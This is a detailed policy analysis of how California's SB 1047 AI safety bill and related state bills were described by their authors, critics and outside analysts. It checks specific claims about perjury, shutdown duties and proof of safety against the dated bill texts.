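# Misrepresentation of AI safety bills and how lawmakers respond

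## The bills and how to judge a description of them

AI safety bills are proposed laws that would make the developers of the most powerful AI models guard against disasters, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon. Legislators in California, New York and other US states have introduced such bills since 2024. Several of the legislators who wrote them complain that opponents, reporters and social media users described the bills falsely. Opponents have often replied that they gave unclear text a fair reading. It can be hard to tell whether a description was false, because a bill's text changes as it moves through a legislature, sometimes every few weeks.

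The most complete case is California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of it, dated from February 7 to September 3, 2024. Until August, the bill would have created a state office called the Frontier Model Division, but the final version did not include it. A newspaper's statement that the bill would create the Division would therefore have been correct in July but wrong in September.

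State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, was the bill's author, meaning the legislator who introduces a bill and carries it through. It also had three co-sponsors, which in California are outside organisations that formally back a bill and help to draft it. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) named them in its April analysis as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

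### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text applied only to "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour, could also produce a covered model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. From 2027, a state body called the Government Operations Agency could change the FLOP thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which rose only with inflation.

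These thresholds were high in 2024. In its June analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models then had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify.

Developers also had duties over "covered model derivatives". These included exact copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and some copies that others had fine-tuned with too little computing power to count as new models. The debate used "open-source" for models whose trained parameters anyone may download and modify. The duties over derivatives mattered most for these models because the original developer cannot control what people do with their copies.

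"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it; or other harms of comparable severity. It did not include harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

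A developer's duties came in stages. Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure, make senior staff responsible for following the protocol, publish a redacted copy and send it to the state Attorney General. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every covered model and derivative under its control. Critics called this a kill switch, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis also used the term, in quotation marks.

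Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for much beyond training and testing. From 2026, the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, with the first due within 30 days after release. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General.

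"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law. California's Civil Code already holds people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted. Under SB 1047, a court would have weighed four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

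The Attorney General would have enforced these requirements through civil lawsuits. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also ask a court for damages or an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it.

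The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. It protected employees from retaliation for reporting dangers, and it called for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. Under one short clause, the new rules would not apply wherever federal law preempted (overrode) them.

### How the text changed

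Wiener's first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no cost threshold. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024", and any model of similar performance, regardless of how much computing power it used. Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability. A developer that made the finding certified it to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the remaining duties. A developer that could not make the finding had to put safeguards in place before training.

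Even the bill's printed text did not always match what Wiener meant. By the April hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee had found that "in 2024" was left over from earlier drafting, and Wiener agreed to strike it.

Date (2024) | Stage | What changed
---|---|---
February 7 | Introduction | Starting point: 10^26 FLOP or similar performance, the developer's own safety finding before training, and a Frontier Model Division
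April 16 | Amendment | A "limited duty exemption" took the place of the positive safety determination
May 16 | The text that the Senate passed, 32–1, on May 21 | Carried the limited duty exemption forward
June 5 | Amendment | By this version a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million
June 20 | Assembly committee amendments | Abolished the exemption, created a Board of Frontier Models, and required an auditor's certificate before release from 2028
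August 19 and 22 | Author's amendments, announced August 15 | Replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, removed criminal penalties for perjury, dropped the Frontier Model Division and set the $10 million floor for fine-tuning
September 29 | Veto | Governor Gavin Newsom refused to sign; the text stayed as the Legislature had passed it

The California Legislature's marked-up print of April 16 shows that day's change, which was partly a change of name, since a developer still had to judge a model before training it. The June amendments were more substantial. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it confusing to ask for a judgement on a model "before it exists", and saw little sense in exempting some of the largest models from a bill that treated size as a sign of risk. After June 20, the bill required every developer of a covered model to write a protocol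 and assess the risks.

Tech Policy Press, which tracks technology legislation, listed the main August amendments, including one that narrowed the Attorney General's power to seek civil penalties before any harm had occurred. The bill's supporters explained the changes in their *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The most disputed amendment changed the standard of care. Earlier versions had required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a dangerous model, and critics read that phrase as a demand for a guarantee. The final text also dropped the auditor's certificate, so a developer needed a yearly audit but not an auditor's approval before releasing a model. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the changes a day later. FastDemocracy, another legislative tracker, records the veto on September 29.

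### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The bill followed a report by an expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The law relies on disclosure, requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. In July 2025, the committee's analysis *CalCompute* (2025) pointed out that the bill set no particular standard for a developer's safety plan and, unlike SB 1047, did not require anyone to keep the ability to shut a model down.

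Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Bores has since become the target of a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money but may not coordinate with candidates.

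### A test for descriptions

A reader can judge a statement about a bill by comparing it with the relevant clause of the version in print on the date the statement was made. The comparison should have one of five outcomes.

1. It contradicts the text of its date. This is a misrepresentation, a word that implies nothing here about the speaker's intent.
2. It was true of an earlier version. Such a statement also contradicts the text of its date, but the speaker may simply have read an old copy.
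3. It is a contested reading: the text allows the interpretation but does not require it.
4. It is a prediction about effects, such as companies leaving the state. The text shows what would have caused the effect and cannot show whether the effect would have followed.
5. It is a value judgement, such as "too strict", on which two careful readers of the same clause can disagree.

A licence is a permission that an authority may refuse, and without which the activity is unlawful. To check the sentence "SB 1047 requires a licence to train a model," a reader can look in the bill for anyone with the power to refuse permission before training starts.

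The Frontier Model Division, the most likely candidate for a licensing body in the February text, had no power to approve or refuse a training run. Developers sent it certifications, and it could charge a fee for receiving them, which looks a little like licensing. Its listed duties were to review reports, publish findings, issue guidance, accredit auditors and advise the Attorney General. The developer made the safety finding itself, and a developer that could not make the finding could still train once the safeguards were in place, unless an unreasonable risk remained. The developer also judged whether such a risk remained, though the Attorney General could sue over that judgement afterwards.

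The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, read the bill more harshly. In June, the Assembly committee quoted the Chamber's argument that the bill prevented the training of frontier models altogether, because a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train it before making the determination. The circular requirement is a good objection, and the committee abolished the exemption partly because of it. But in concluding that no frontier model could be trained, the Chamber overlooked the option of training without the exemption, which the February and March texts set out at length. The committee's account of the June 5 version also supports this reading, since a model that qualified for the exemption escaped later duties that would have had no purpose if nobody could train a model without it.

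Under the final text, the developer had to send a redacted protocol to the Attorney General before training and could then begin. No clause provided for a reply from the Attorney General. The licence sentence therefore contradicts the February, June and final texts. Relying on an old copy of the bill doesn't excuse the error, so the sentence belongs under the first outcome.

Small changes to the sentence turn it into a different kind of claim. "Developers must judge a model's safety before training it" was accurate until June 20 and out of date afterwards. "SB 1047 requires a licence to release a model" is a contested reading of the June 20 text, because from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited private auditor. Whether that amounts to a licence depends on how much weight one gives the accreditation. In the document that proposed the certificate, the committee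 also wrote that the bill created no "state-sponsored licensing regime". The committee was plainly right about training but was taking a side on release. "Developers will wait for a nod from Sacramento before they train anything" is a prediction, and "The state should have no say in who trains a model" is a value judgement.

The test is hard to apply in some cases. Wiener announced the amendments on 15 August, but the amended text is dated 19 August. A critic who attacked "reasonable assurance" on 16 August was therefore describing the version in print correctly, though a fair critic would have mentioned the announcement. The Government Operations Agency was to write binding rules for audits by 2027, so any confident statement in 2024 about what an audit would involve was a prediction, whichever side made it. Under the final text, courts were to construe the Act liberally, in favour of its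 purposes, which gave critics some ground for assuming that a judge would settle a doubtful clause against the developer. That instruction could support a contested reading of the Act, but not a claim that its wording ruled out.

Supporters' descriptions have to pass the same test. The Assembly committee said it wanted to "set the record straight" about the bill, then wrote that its requirements were "not onerous", which is a value judgement, and that it would not create exorbitant costs for startups, which is a prediction. It also wrote that the requirements affected only models that cost over $100 million to train. Under the June amendments, however, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP took on a developer's duties regardless of what it had spent. If 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, the fine-tuning would have cost around $30 million. The committee's claim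 is true if one counts the cost of the original model, but not if one counts only what the company itself paid, so it is also a contested reading.

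## What authors, critics and outside analysts say went wrong

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 accuse each other of describing the bill inaccurately. Wiener and his allies say technology investors spread falsehoods and kept repeating them after he had corrected them. The investors, along with several critics who had less money at stake, reply that they fairly interpreted a loosely drafted bill and that Wiener made it sound milder than it was. Several outside analysts found a mix of false statements, unclear clauses and honest disagreement.

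### The case against the investors

On July 1, 2024, Wiener wrote to Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm also known as a16z. In his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he objected to what the firms had told startup founders and the public in letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website. He told Lawfare that two other critics, the AI developer Anthropic and the code-sharing site GitHub, had engaged in good faith.

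In CalMatters' *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt innovation*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's co-sponsors, accused Google and Meta of hypocrisy. Gandhi argued that they had made grand safety promises on the world stage, then lobbied against a bill that would have turned those promises into law. Gandhi called the warnings about startups leaving the state "fearmongering". But Gandhi wrote that the bill applied only to companies spending "hundreds of millions" on the most advanced models. That description overstated the $100 million threshold and left out fine-tuning.

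The fullest version of the accusation appears in *Lies and deception*, by Shakeel Hashim, who runs the AI newsletter Transformer, and the journalist Garrison Lovely. They said that two false claims dominated a16z's campaign. The first was that developers would have to prove that their models could not possibly be used for anything hazardous. When a16z wrote this, the bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that the phrase did not mean certainty. The second was that the full shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI. Wiener had explained that the bill never required developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control, and he had amended it to make this clearer.

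Hashim and Lovely put the most weight on the repetition, because a claim is harder to excuse as a misreading when a firm makes it again after the bill's author has written to correct it. They also objected that a16z warned of criminal liability without mentioning that it applied only to people who intentionally lied to the government. The firm complained that nobody with real expertise had helped to write the bill, although Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who has developed some of the field's leading tests, had contributed to it. In their account, more reputable people, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and members of Congress, then repeated the claims until others cited them as fact.

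Hashim and Lovely cite an open letter on AI policy that a16z sent President Biden in November 2023 as evidence that the firm would say what suited it. Researchers often call AI models "black boxes" because nobody can fully trace why a model produces a particular output. According to the letter, recent advances had "resolved" this problem, a claim that made open-source models look safer. The firm also made the claim to the UK Parliament. The head of the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models called it "massively against the scientific consensus". Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, later retracted it. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, admitted that the claim was false and said he had not proofread the letter. Months after the retraction, Casado still had the letter pinned to the top of his Twitter page.

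The episode shows that a16z gave two governments a false technical assurance that served its own interests, but not that anyone lied. Casado admitted that the claim was false, which Hashim and Lovely describe as "confessing the lie", but people also sign false statements through carelessness. The episode happened before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so it bears on how far to trust the firm, not on whether its reading of the bill was wrong.

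Hashim and Lovely accepted that there was a reasonable case against the bill and named Timothy B. Lee and Dean Ball as critics who had made it in good faith. This concession was significant because Lee and Ball shared a16z's main worry about open-source models.

### The case for the critics

On August 2, a16z (2024) answered Wiener in a 14-page letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The firm rejected the label of fearmonger and argued that Wiener himself had made legal claims that a plain reading of the bill did not support. Its seven objections were that the bill would burden startups, deter innovation through criminal penalties, create new civil liability, hurt California's economy, leave key terms vague, impose a kill switch on new models and favour closed models over open-source ones. The firm also argued that the bill interfered unconstitutionally with commerce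 between states, reached beyond California's borders and duplicated existing laws against weapons and cyberattacks.

The letter is strongest where it stays close to the bill's wording. Wiener had written that the shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control, but a16z pointed out that the bill attached that condition to covered model derivatives, not to covered models themselves. Wiener had also written that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, but the version in print set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The bill stated that "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty, but it did not specify how much less would suffice.

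The firm also objected to the sworn statements on practical grounds. Company officers would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, how large a harm their model might reasonably cause. That is a matter of judgement, and a16z predicted that lawyers would tell startups to list every conceivable risk to be safe, which would make the statements less informative. It cited research on financial disclosure that found analysts made worse decisions when companies disclosed too much.

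a16z conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. In the same passage, it warned that officers might face criminal liability for leaving out a dire consequence, however unlikely. These statements are hard to reconcile, because an officer who honestly judged a risk too remote to mention would not be lying on purpose.

The a16z letter also made claims that the bill's text does not support. It said that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but a small modification produced a derivative, for which the original developer remained responsible. To show that the thresholds were low, a16z listed Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4 as existing models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP. None of them came from the kind of small company the firm said it was defending. The comparison was also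 wrong, because 3 × 10^25 FLOP was the threshold for fine-tuning, while the figures for the three models were for training from scratch.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener five days after a16z did. She argued that the science of AI safety was at an early stage, so developers had no standard tests to confirm whether a model could cause a critical harm (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also argued that the bill focused on hypothetical disasters while largely ignoring harms that people already suffered, such as discrimination and misinformation.

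She also expected companies to stop releasing open-source models if they were liable for what others did with them, and doubted that any entrepreneur would build a product on a model its developer could switch off. She cited a federal report from the previous month that advised against restricting open-source models for the time being.

Lofgren conceded that Wiener's intentions were good and that dangerous open-source models might justify such precautions if the evidence changed. She also supported the public computing cluster and the protection of whistleblowers. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener called some of her claims factually inaccurate. But most of her letter consists of predictions and judgements about priorities, which the bill's text could not disprove.

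Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research lab Answer.AI, accepted Wiener's aims for the sake of argument and asked whether the bill would achieve them. His position changed as he studied the bill. In April, he told its drafters in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) that their definition of a covered model was far too broad. Two months later, he argued in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) that the bill would miss nearly all large models.

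Howard's June argument was based on the difference between a model and a system. The bill defined an AI model partly by its ability to work out how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. Developers first train a "base model", which only predicts missing words, and then fine-tune it into something useful such as a chatbot. Nearly all the computing power goes into the base model, which Howard thought fell outside the definition. His reading is contested, since a court might well have decided that predicted text is an output that can influence its surroundings.

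Howard argued that closing the gap would create a worse problem. His example was Qwen 2, a Chinese model that repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and the detention of Uyghurs. Other people fine-tuned a copy for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, and the copy gave very different answers to the same questions. Under Wiener's proposed rule, the original developer would have remained responsible for the new behaviour, because the fine-tuning had used less than a quarter of the original computing power. Howard concluded that nobody could show an open-source model to be safe before its release, since anyone could change it afterwards with little extra training.

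He wanted the bill to regulate systems in use, not the release of models. He later added an update saying that information from the California Legislature's privacy committee had shown the definition was originally meant for systems, and that his objections stemmed from a drafting error.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, raised a similar concern in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published in July. He wrote that Wiener had narrowed the bill in important ways and that some critics were attacking provisions it no longer contained, but he thought they were right about open-source models. Meta trains its Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bomb-making, but anyone who downloads one can remove the refusals by fine-tuning it. The bill might have required Meta to certify that such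 altered copies posed no unreasonable risk, and the only sure way to comply might have been to keep the model private.

Lee added that it was unclear whether a company could defend itself by pointing to a model's benefits, such as finding security flaws before criminals did. When a law has several possible meanings and one of them could cost a company millions of dollars, a good lawyer advises it to assume the worst, so an unclear clause can change what companies do long before a judge rules on it. This is the critics' best argument, because it requires no false statement about the bill.

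Lee's article also weakens a16z's argument that technical progress would soon bring many startups under the bill. Lee pointed out that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so the fixed $100 million threshold would let companies train more and more powerful models without being covered.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, was one of the earliest critics. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, written for Hyperdimensional the week Wiener introduced the bill, he correctly noted that its clause on models of similar performance could apply to startups. Wiener had removed the clause by June. Ball, who told readers he was not a lawyer, also wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. That was incorrect, because perjury requires knowingly making a false statement.

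After the August amendments, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the bill plainly pointed away from open-source models at the frontier, and that he wished its supporters were "more transparent about this". His complaint had some basis. Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator that he did not want to shut down open source. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, told Lee more bluntly that if it stopped companies from releasing open-source frontier models, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped."

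Ball conceded that if models became as dangerous as the bill's supporters feared, something like the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to respond. He did not believe that models had become that dangerous by 2024.

### Analysts who found a mixture

Two days before the veto, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). The analysis found that opponents had misrepresented the bill on four subjects: how sure developers had to be about safety, what counted as perjury, which models needed a shutdown capability and which developers the bill covered. It also acknowledged problems in the drafting. Under the May 16 version, for instance, one company could alter another's model indefinitely while the original developer remained liable for it.

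Brookings was most careful about Li's claim that the "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI, calling the question of whether Li had misrepresented the bill "more ambiguous". Li made the claim after the June 20 amendments, which limited the shutdown duty for derivatives, including unmodified copies, to those "controlled by a developer". Under that limit, a company that had released a model did not need to be able to shut down other people's copies, and Li was wrong. But the same definition also covered "a covered model" without that limit, which could be taken to include a model already released to the public.

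This was the gap a16z had found on August 2. On August 11, Wiener told Lofgren that the bill was clear on the point. The August amendments then added the missing condition that covered models, too, had to be under the developer's control. Wiener may well have meant this from the start, but the change is hard to explain if the earlier wording was as clear as he said.

Brookings made mistakes of its own. It accused a16z of misconstruing the bill by writing that fine-tuning was covered "regardless of training costs", but the firm was right on the date of its letter, because the $10 million floor was added only later that month. Brookings also wrote that the final bill let the Attorney General sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had occurred. That limit applied to civil penalties but not to injunctions. Two weeks earlier, Kohler (2024) had described the Attorney General's powers correctly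 in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

The blogger Scott Alexander supported the bill but found some objections to it reasonable. In Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, written while the Senate was still considering the bill, he said many people were "outright lying" about it or at least heavily misrepresenting it. He dismissed the fears about perjury and an outright ban on open-source AI. But like the Assembly committee in June, he thought it odd to make a developer judge a model before training it, and he wanted the rules on derivatives clarified.

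On the shutdown duty, Alexander admitted that the definition was "a little ambiguous" and relied on an assurance that Wiener's office had given to the magazine Asterisk. A company deciding whether to release a model would have wanted that assurance in the bill itself. With the kind of candour Ball was asking for, Alexander also wrote that the bill might eventually stop companies from releasing models as open source once they could help to build nuclear weapons, and that he thought this was a good thing.

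Accountable AI's *SB 1047* was similarly balanced. It reported that many opponents ignored the $100 million threshold entirely, but took seriously the danger that the bill would discourage open-source models.

Even if the bill had been perfectly clear and both sides had quoted it accurately, it would still have had opponents. Kohler traced the dispute to differences over whether advanced models might cause a catastrophe, whether Congress would act in time, and whether it would be better to regulate the misuse of models than their development.

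### What each side had to gain

Andreessen Horowitz had an obvious financial interest, since by its own account its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including developers of open-source models. The firm presented itself as a defender of small companies, but *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) pointed out that it had also invested in OpenAI and Facebook, and that its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Facebook's board. The firm had recently backed Li's startup too, which Fortune did not mention when it published her article against the bill. Lovely also reported that Lofgren had received hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capitalists, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team.

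Opponents, in turn, looked at who funded the bill's supporters. Fortune (2024) reported that organisations linked to effective altruism had backed it, some of them with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members see AI as a threat to human survival. Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator, wrote, "EA just doing EA things." From the New World, a publication hostile to the bill, said that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had funded the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks leads.

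Pirate Wires (2024) went further, saying the Center had drafted the bill "in all but name". It also reported that the Center had proposed strict rules earlier that year for models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of SB 1047's threshold. If so, critics had some reason to suspect the bill's backers would later want it to cover smaller models. Lee reported that Hendrycks put the chance that powerful AI would endanger humanity's existence at 80 percent. Someone who believes that will accept a lot of harm to open-source development, and may be tempted to play it down.

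The investors stood to lose money, whereas the bill's funders were spending it on a cause they believed in. One signatory of the *Open Letter* that asked Newsom for a veto alleged that supporters had set up companies to profit from the bill, but named none. The 228 signatories included at least three people from a16z or its cryptocurrency arm, as well as professors and doctoral students from Berkeley and other universities, many with no apparent stake in the firm. Their signatures suggest that investors were not the only people who found the bill alarming, though some signatories may have learned about it from the investors' campaign.

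### What they have said since

None of the main critics appears to have withdrawn the central arguments against SB 1047. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren praised the decision in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024), repeating that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and come from the federal government. Ball later worked on AI policy at the White House, but that job had ended by August 2025, when the newsletter *AI #129* appeared.

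Casado told a conference in December 2024 that he no longer wanted to drive the conversation about AI regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). He had rejoined that conversation by the following August. In *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), he and his fellow partner Anjney Midha welcomed Washington's shift from pausing AI to winning a race, and discussed why people had wrongly compared open-source models to nuclear weapons.

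Supporters of SB 1047 found some vindication in the recommendations of an expert group, including Li, that Newsom convened after the veto. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the group's proposed policies mostly matched those he had just rejected, though it said little about legal liability. The critics can also claim some vindication, because SB 53 left out the liability for catastrophic harm and the shutdown duty, which Lee, Ball and Lofgren had said would drive companies away from open source.

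### Where the accounts part

The two sides disagreed less about what the text meant than their rhetoric suggests. Brookings and Alexander, who both thought opponents had misrepresented the bill, also found the shutdown clause ambiguous, and Wiener amended it. The harder question is how much responsibility a developer would have kept for other people's versions of its model. Courts would have had to decide that if the bill had not been vetoed.

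Hashim and Lovely trace the falsehoods to a16z and the people who repeated its claims. But Ball was warning about felony charges and the end of open-source AI in February, and Howard was attacking the shutdown duty in April, months before a16z's letter. The firm could have amplified these arguments without inventing them. A claim that several people reached separately is more likely to have some basis in the bill's wording, although they could also have made the same mistake.

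The accounts also differ on whether replying to critics helps. Hashim and Lovely describe claims that persisted despite every correction, yet a16z made a concession on perjury after Wiener wrote to it. Changing the bill seems to have worked better than explaining it. A fierce opponent acknowledged in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that the August amendments had "genuinely improved" the bill, most of all on criminal liability, but still opposed it for other reasons.

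Brookings thought that false claims about guarantees of safety had probably helped get "reasonable assurance" removed from the bill. But it considered the weakening of the bill's enforcement powers the most significant amendment, and attributed that change to a request from Anthropic, one of the critics Wiener had praised for good faith.

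## Claims about prison, guarantees of safety and lawsuits

Y Combinator claimed in its letter opposing SB 1047 that AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener quoted the sentence in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* on July 1, 2024, and called it categorically false. Judging by LegiScan's dates, Y Combinator was writing about either the June 5 or the June 20 version of the bill, so the claim has to be checked against both.

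### What company officers had to swear

The June 5 print of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required several sworn statements from developers. A developer that claimed the limited duty exemption had to certify, under penalty of perjury, why its model qualified. A developer without the exemption had to certify its testing methods and results within 30 days after release, and its chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign another certification every year.

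The June 20 amendments removed the exemption but kept the sworn certificates (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). The officer had to describe the critical harms that the model "may reasonably cause or enable", report the results of the company's risk assessment, and estimate the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent those harms. The officer also had to explain how they had checked the company's compliance.

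To convict someone of perjury in California, a prosecutor must show that the person wilfully stated that something was true "even though [they] knew it was false", as quoted by Brookings. A developer who fails to anticipate a misuse does not know about it, so cannot be lying about it. Y Combinator's sentence contradicts both June texts and is a misrepresentation.

Under the June 5 text, the consequence of poor foresight was civil. A developer that overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk, such as one that a rival with a comparable model had already found, lost the benefit of the exemption and had to meet the bill's other duties. The text excused a good-faith error about the exemption if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. Both clauses were removed along with the exemption on June 20.

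Wiener answered that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and that neither are harms that result from a model or wrong predictions about its performance. He was right about the law. But he also wrote that critics were spreading fear of "criminal exposure that simply does not exist in the bill". Taken alone, that sentence is wrong, because an officer who lied in a certificate could have been prosecuted. Wiener acknowledged in his next paragraph that criminal liability was limited to people who intentionally lie to the government.

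The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, disputed his denials in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. The article quoted the perjury clause and correctly stated that California punishes perjury with up to four years in prison. But it also described a hypothetical hacker who writes his own malicious code and uses AI only for the email that delivers it. The group suggested that the AI's developer might be investigated for perjury, and compared this to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers had used a Mustang. The comparison misdescribes the clause, because perjury would have depended on what the developer had sworn, not on what the hacker did with the model.

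Another critic, whom Brookings quotes without naming, wrote that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" to jail developers for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". The Division had no power to arrest or charge anyone, so this claim is also a misrepresentation.

### What Andreessen Horowitz said about prison

Andreessen Horowitz was more careful than Y Combinator, at least at first. On June 19 it published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an edited interview from its podcast. According to its introduction, "misrepresenting a model's capabilities to this agency could land a developer in jail". That is accurate if "misrepresenting" means lying, as most people would take it in a sentence about perjury.

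The interview itself described the perjury clause less accurately than the introduction did. Midha objected to "imposing civil and criminal liability on model developers when downstream users do something bad". No version of the clause did that. He then predicted that no rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance the technology.

Wiener also criticized a milder sentence on the same page, which said the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model ...". He called it misleading because it did not mention that criminal liability applied only to people who lied. The sentence was accurate, though Wiener had reason to worry about how founders would understand it next to Midha's remarks.

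The firm defended the statement on August 2 in a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), when the July 3 version of the bill was current. It corrected Wiener by pointing out that the standard for perjury was "willfulness", meaning a willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the facts. The correction helps the firm's case very little, because an officer still had to know the facts.

The firm's warning about officers who left out an unlikely disaster contradicts the text. The clause the firm quoted covered only harms that the model might "reasonably" cause, so a certificate could leave out a wildly improbable one and still be complete.

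The firm's objection to making officers swear to forecasts was stronger. Officers also had to certify under oath that the company had complied with legal standards, and a court might later disagree. An honest forecast that turns out wrong is not perjury, but a prosecutor could try to show that the officer never believed it. An old email showing that the officer had dismissed an engineer's warning about the risk might be enough to start an investigation.

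Brookings reported that some critics feared that an ambitious prosecutor might use the bill this way. It added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove. The prediction that officers would hesitate to sign is still plausible, since people can fear an investigation even if they don't expect to be convicted.

a16z also wrote that, to its knowledge, software developers had never before had to swear to the risks of their products before putting them on sale. That timing fits the June 5 text, under which a developer claiming the exemption certified before training. From June 20, the first certificate was due up to 30 days after release, and the final text kept that deadline. The firm's description of the timing was therefore true of an earlier version.

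The August amendments removed the oath. The version that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required the officer to sign an ordinary "statement of compliance" with much the same contents, including the forecasts. Brookings wrote that California's standard civil liability for lying in documents sent to the government replaced perjury, and doubted that the change would matter much in practice.

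By then, opponents had largely turned to other objections. In a coalition letter of August 23, published by the trade association CCIA (2024), they acknowledged that the amendments had "touched on" the penalty of perjury. They still called the liability risks for developers "untenable", which is a value judgement.

### Whether developers had to prove their models safe

Critics also said that developers would have to prove that no use of their model could cause a catastrophe. Brookings found versions of this claim that used "prove", "guarantee" and "certify". In the June 19 interview, Midha said developers had to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for any hazardous capability, and asked how anyone could prove a negative.

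The bill text in print that day included a definition Wiener had added two weeks earlier: "'Reasonable assurance' does not mean full certainty or practical certainty." Midha's claim contradicts this definition and is a misrepresentation. Mondaq's *California Dreamin*, a law firm's summary from July, correctly described the duty as a protocol that provides reasonable assurance.

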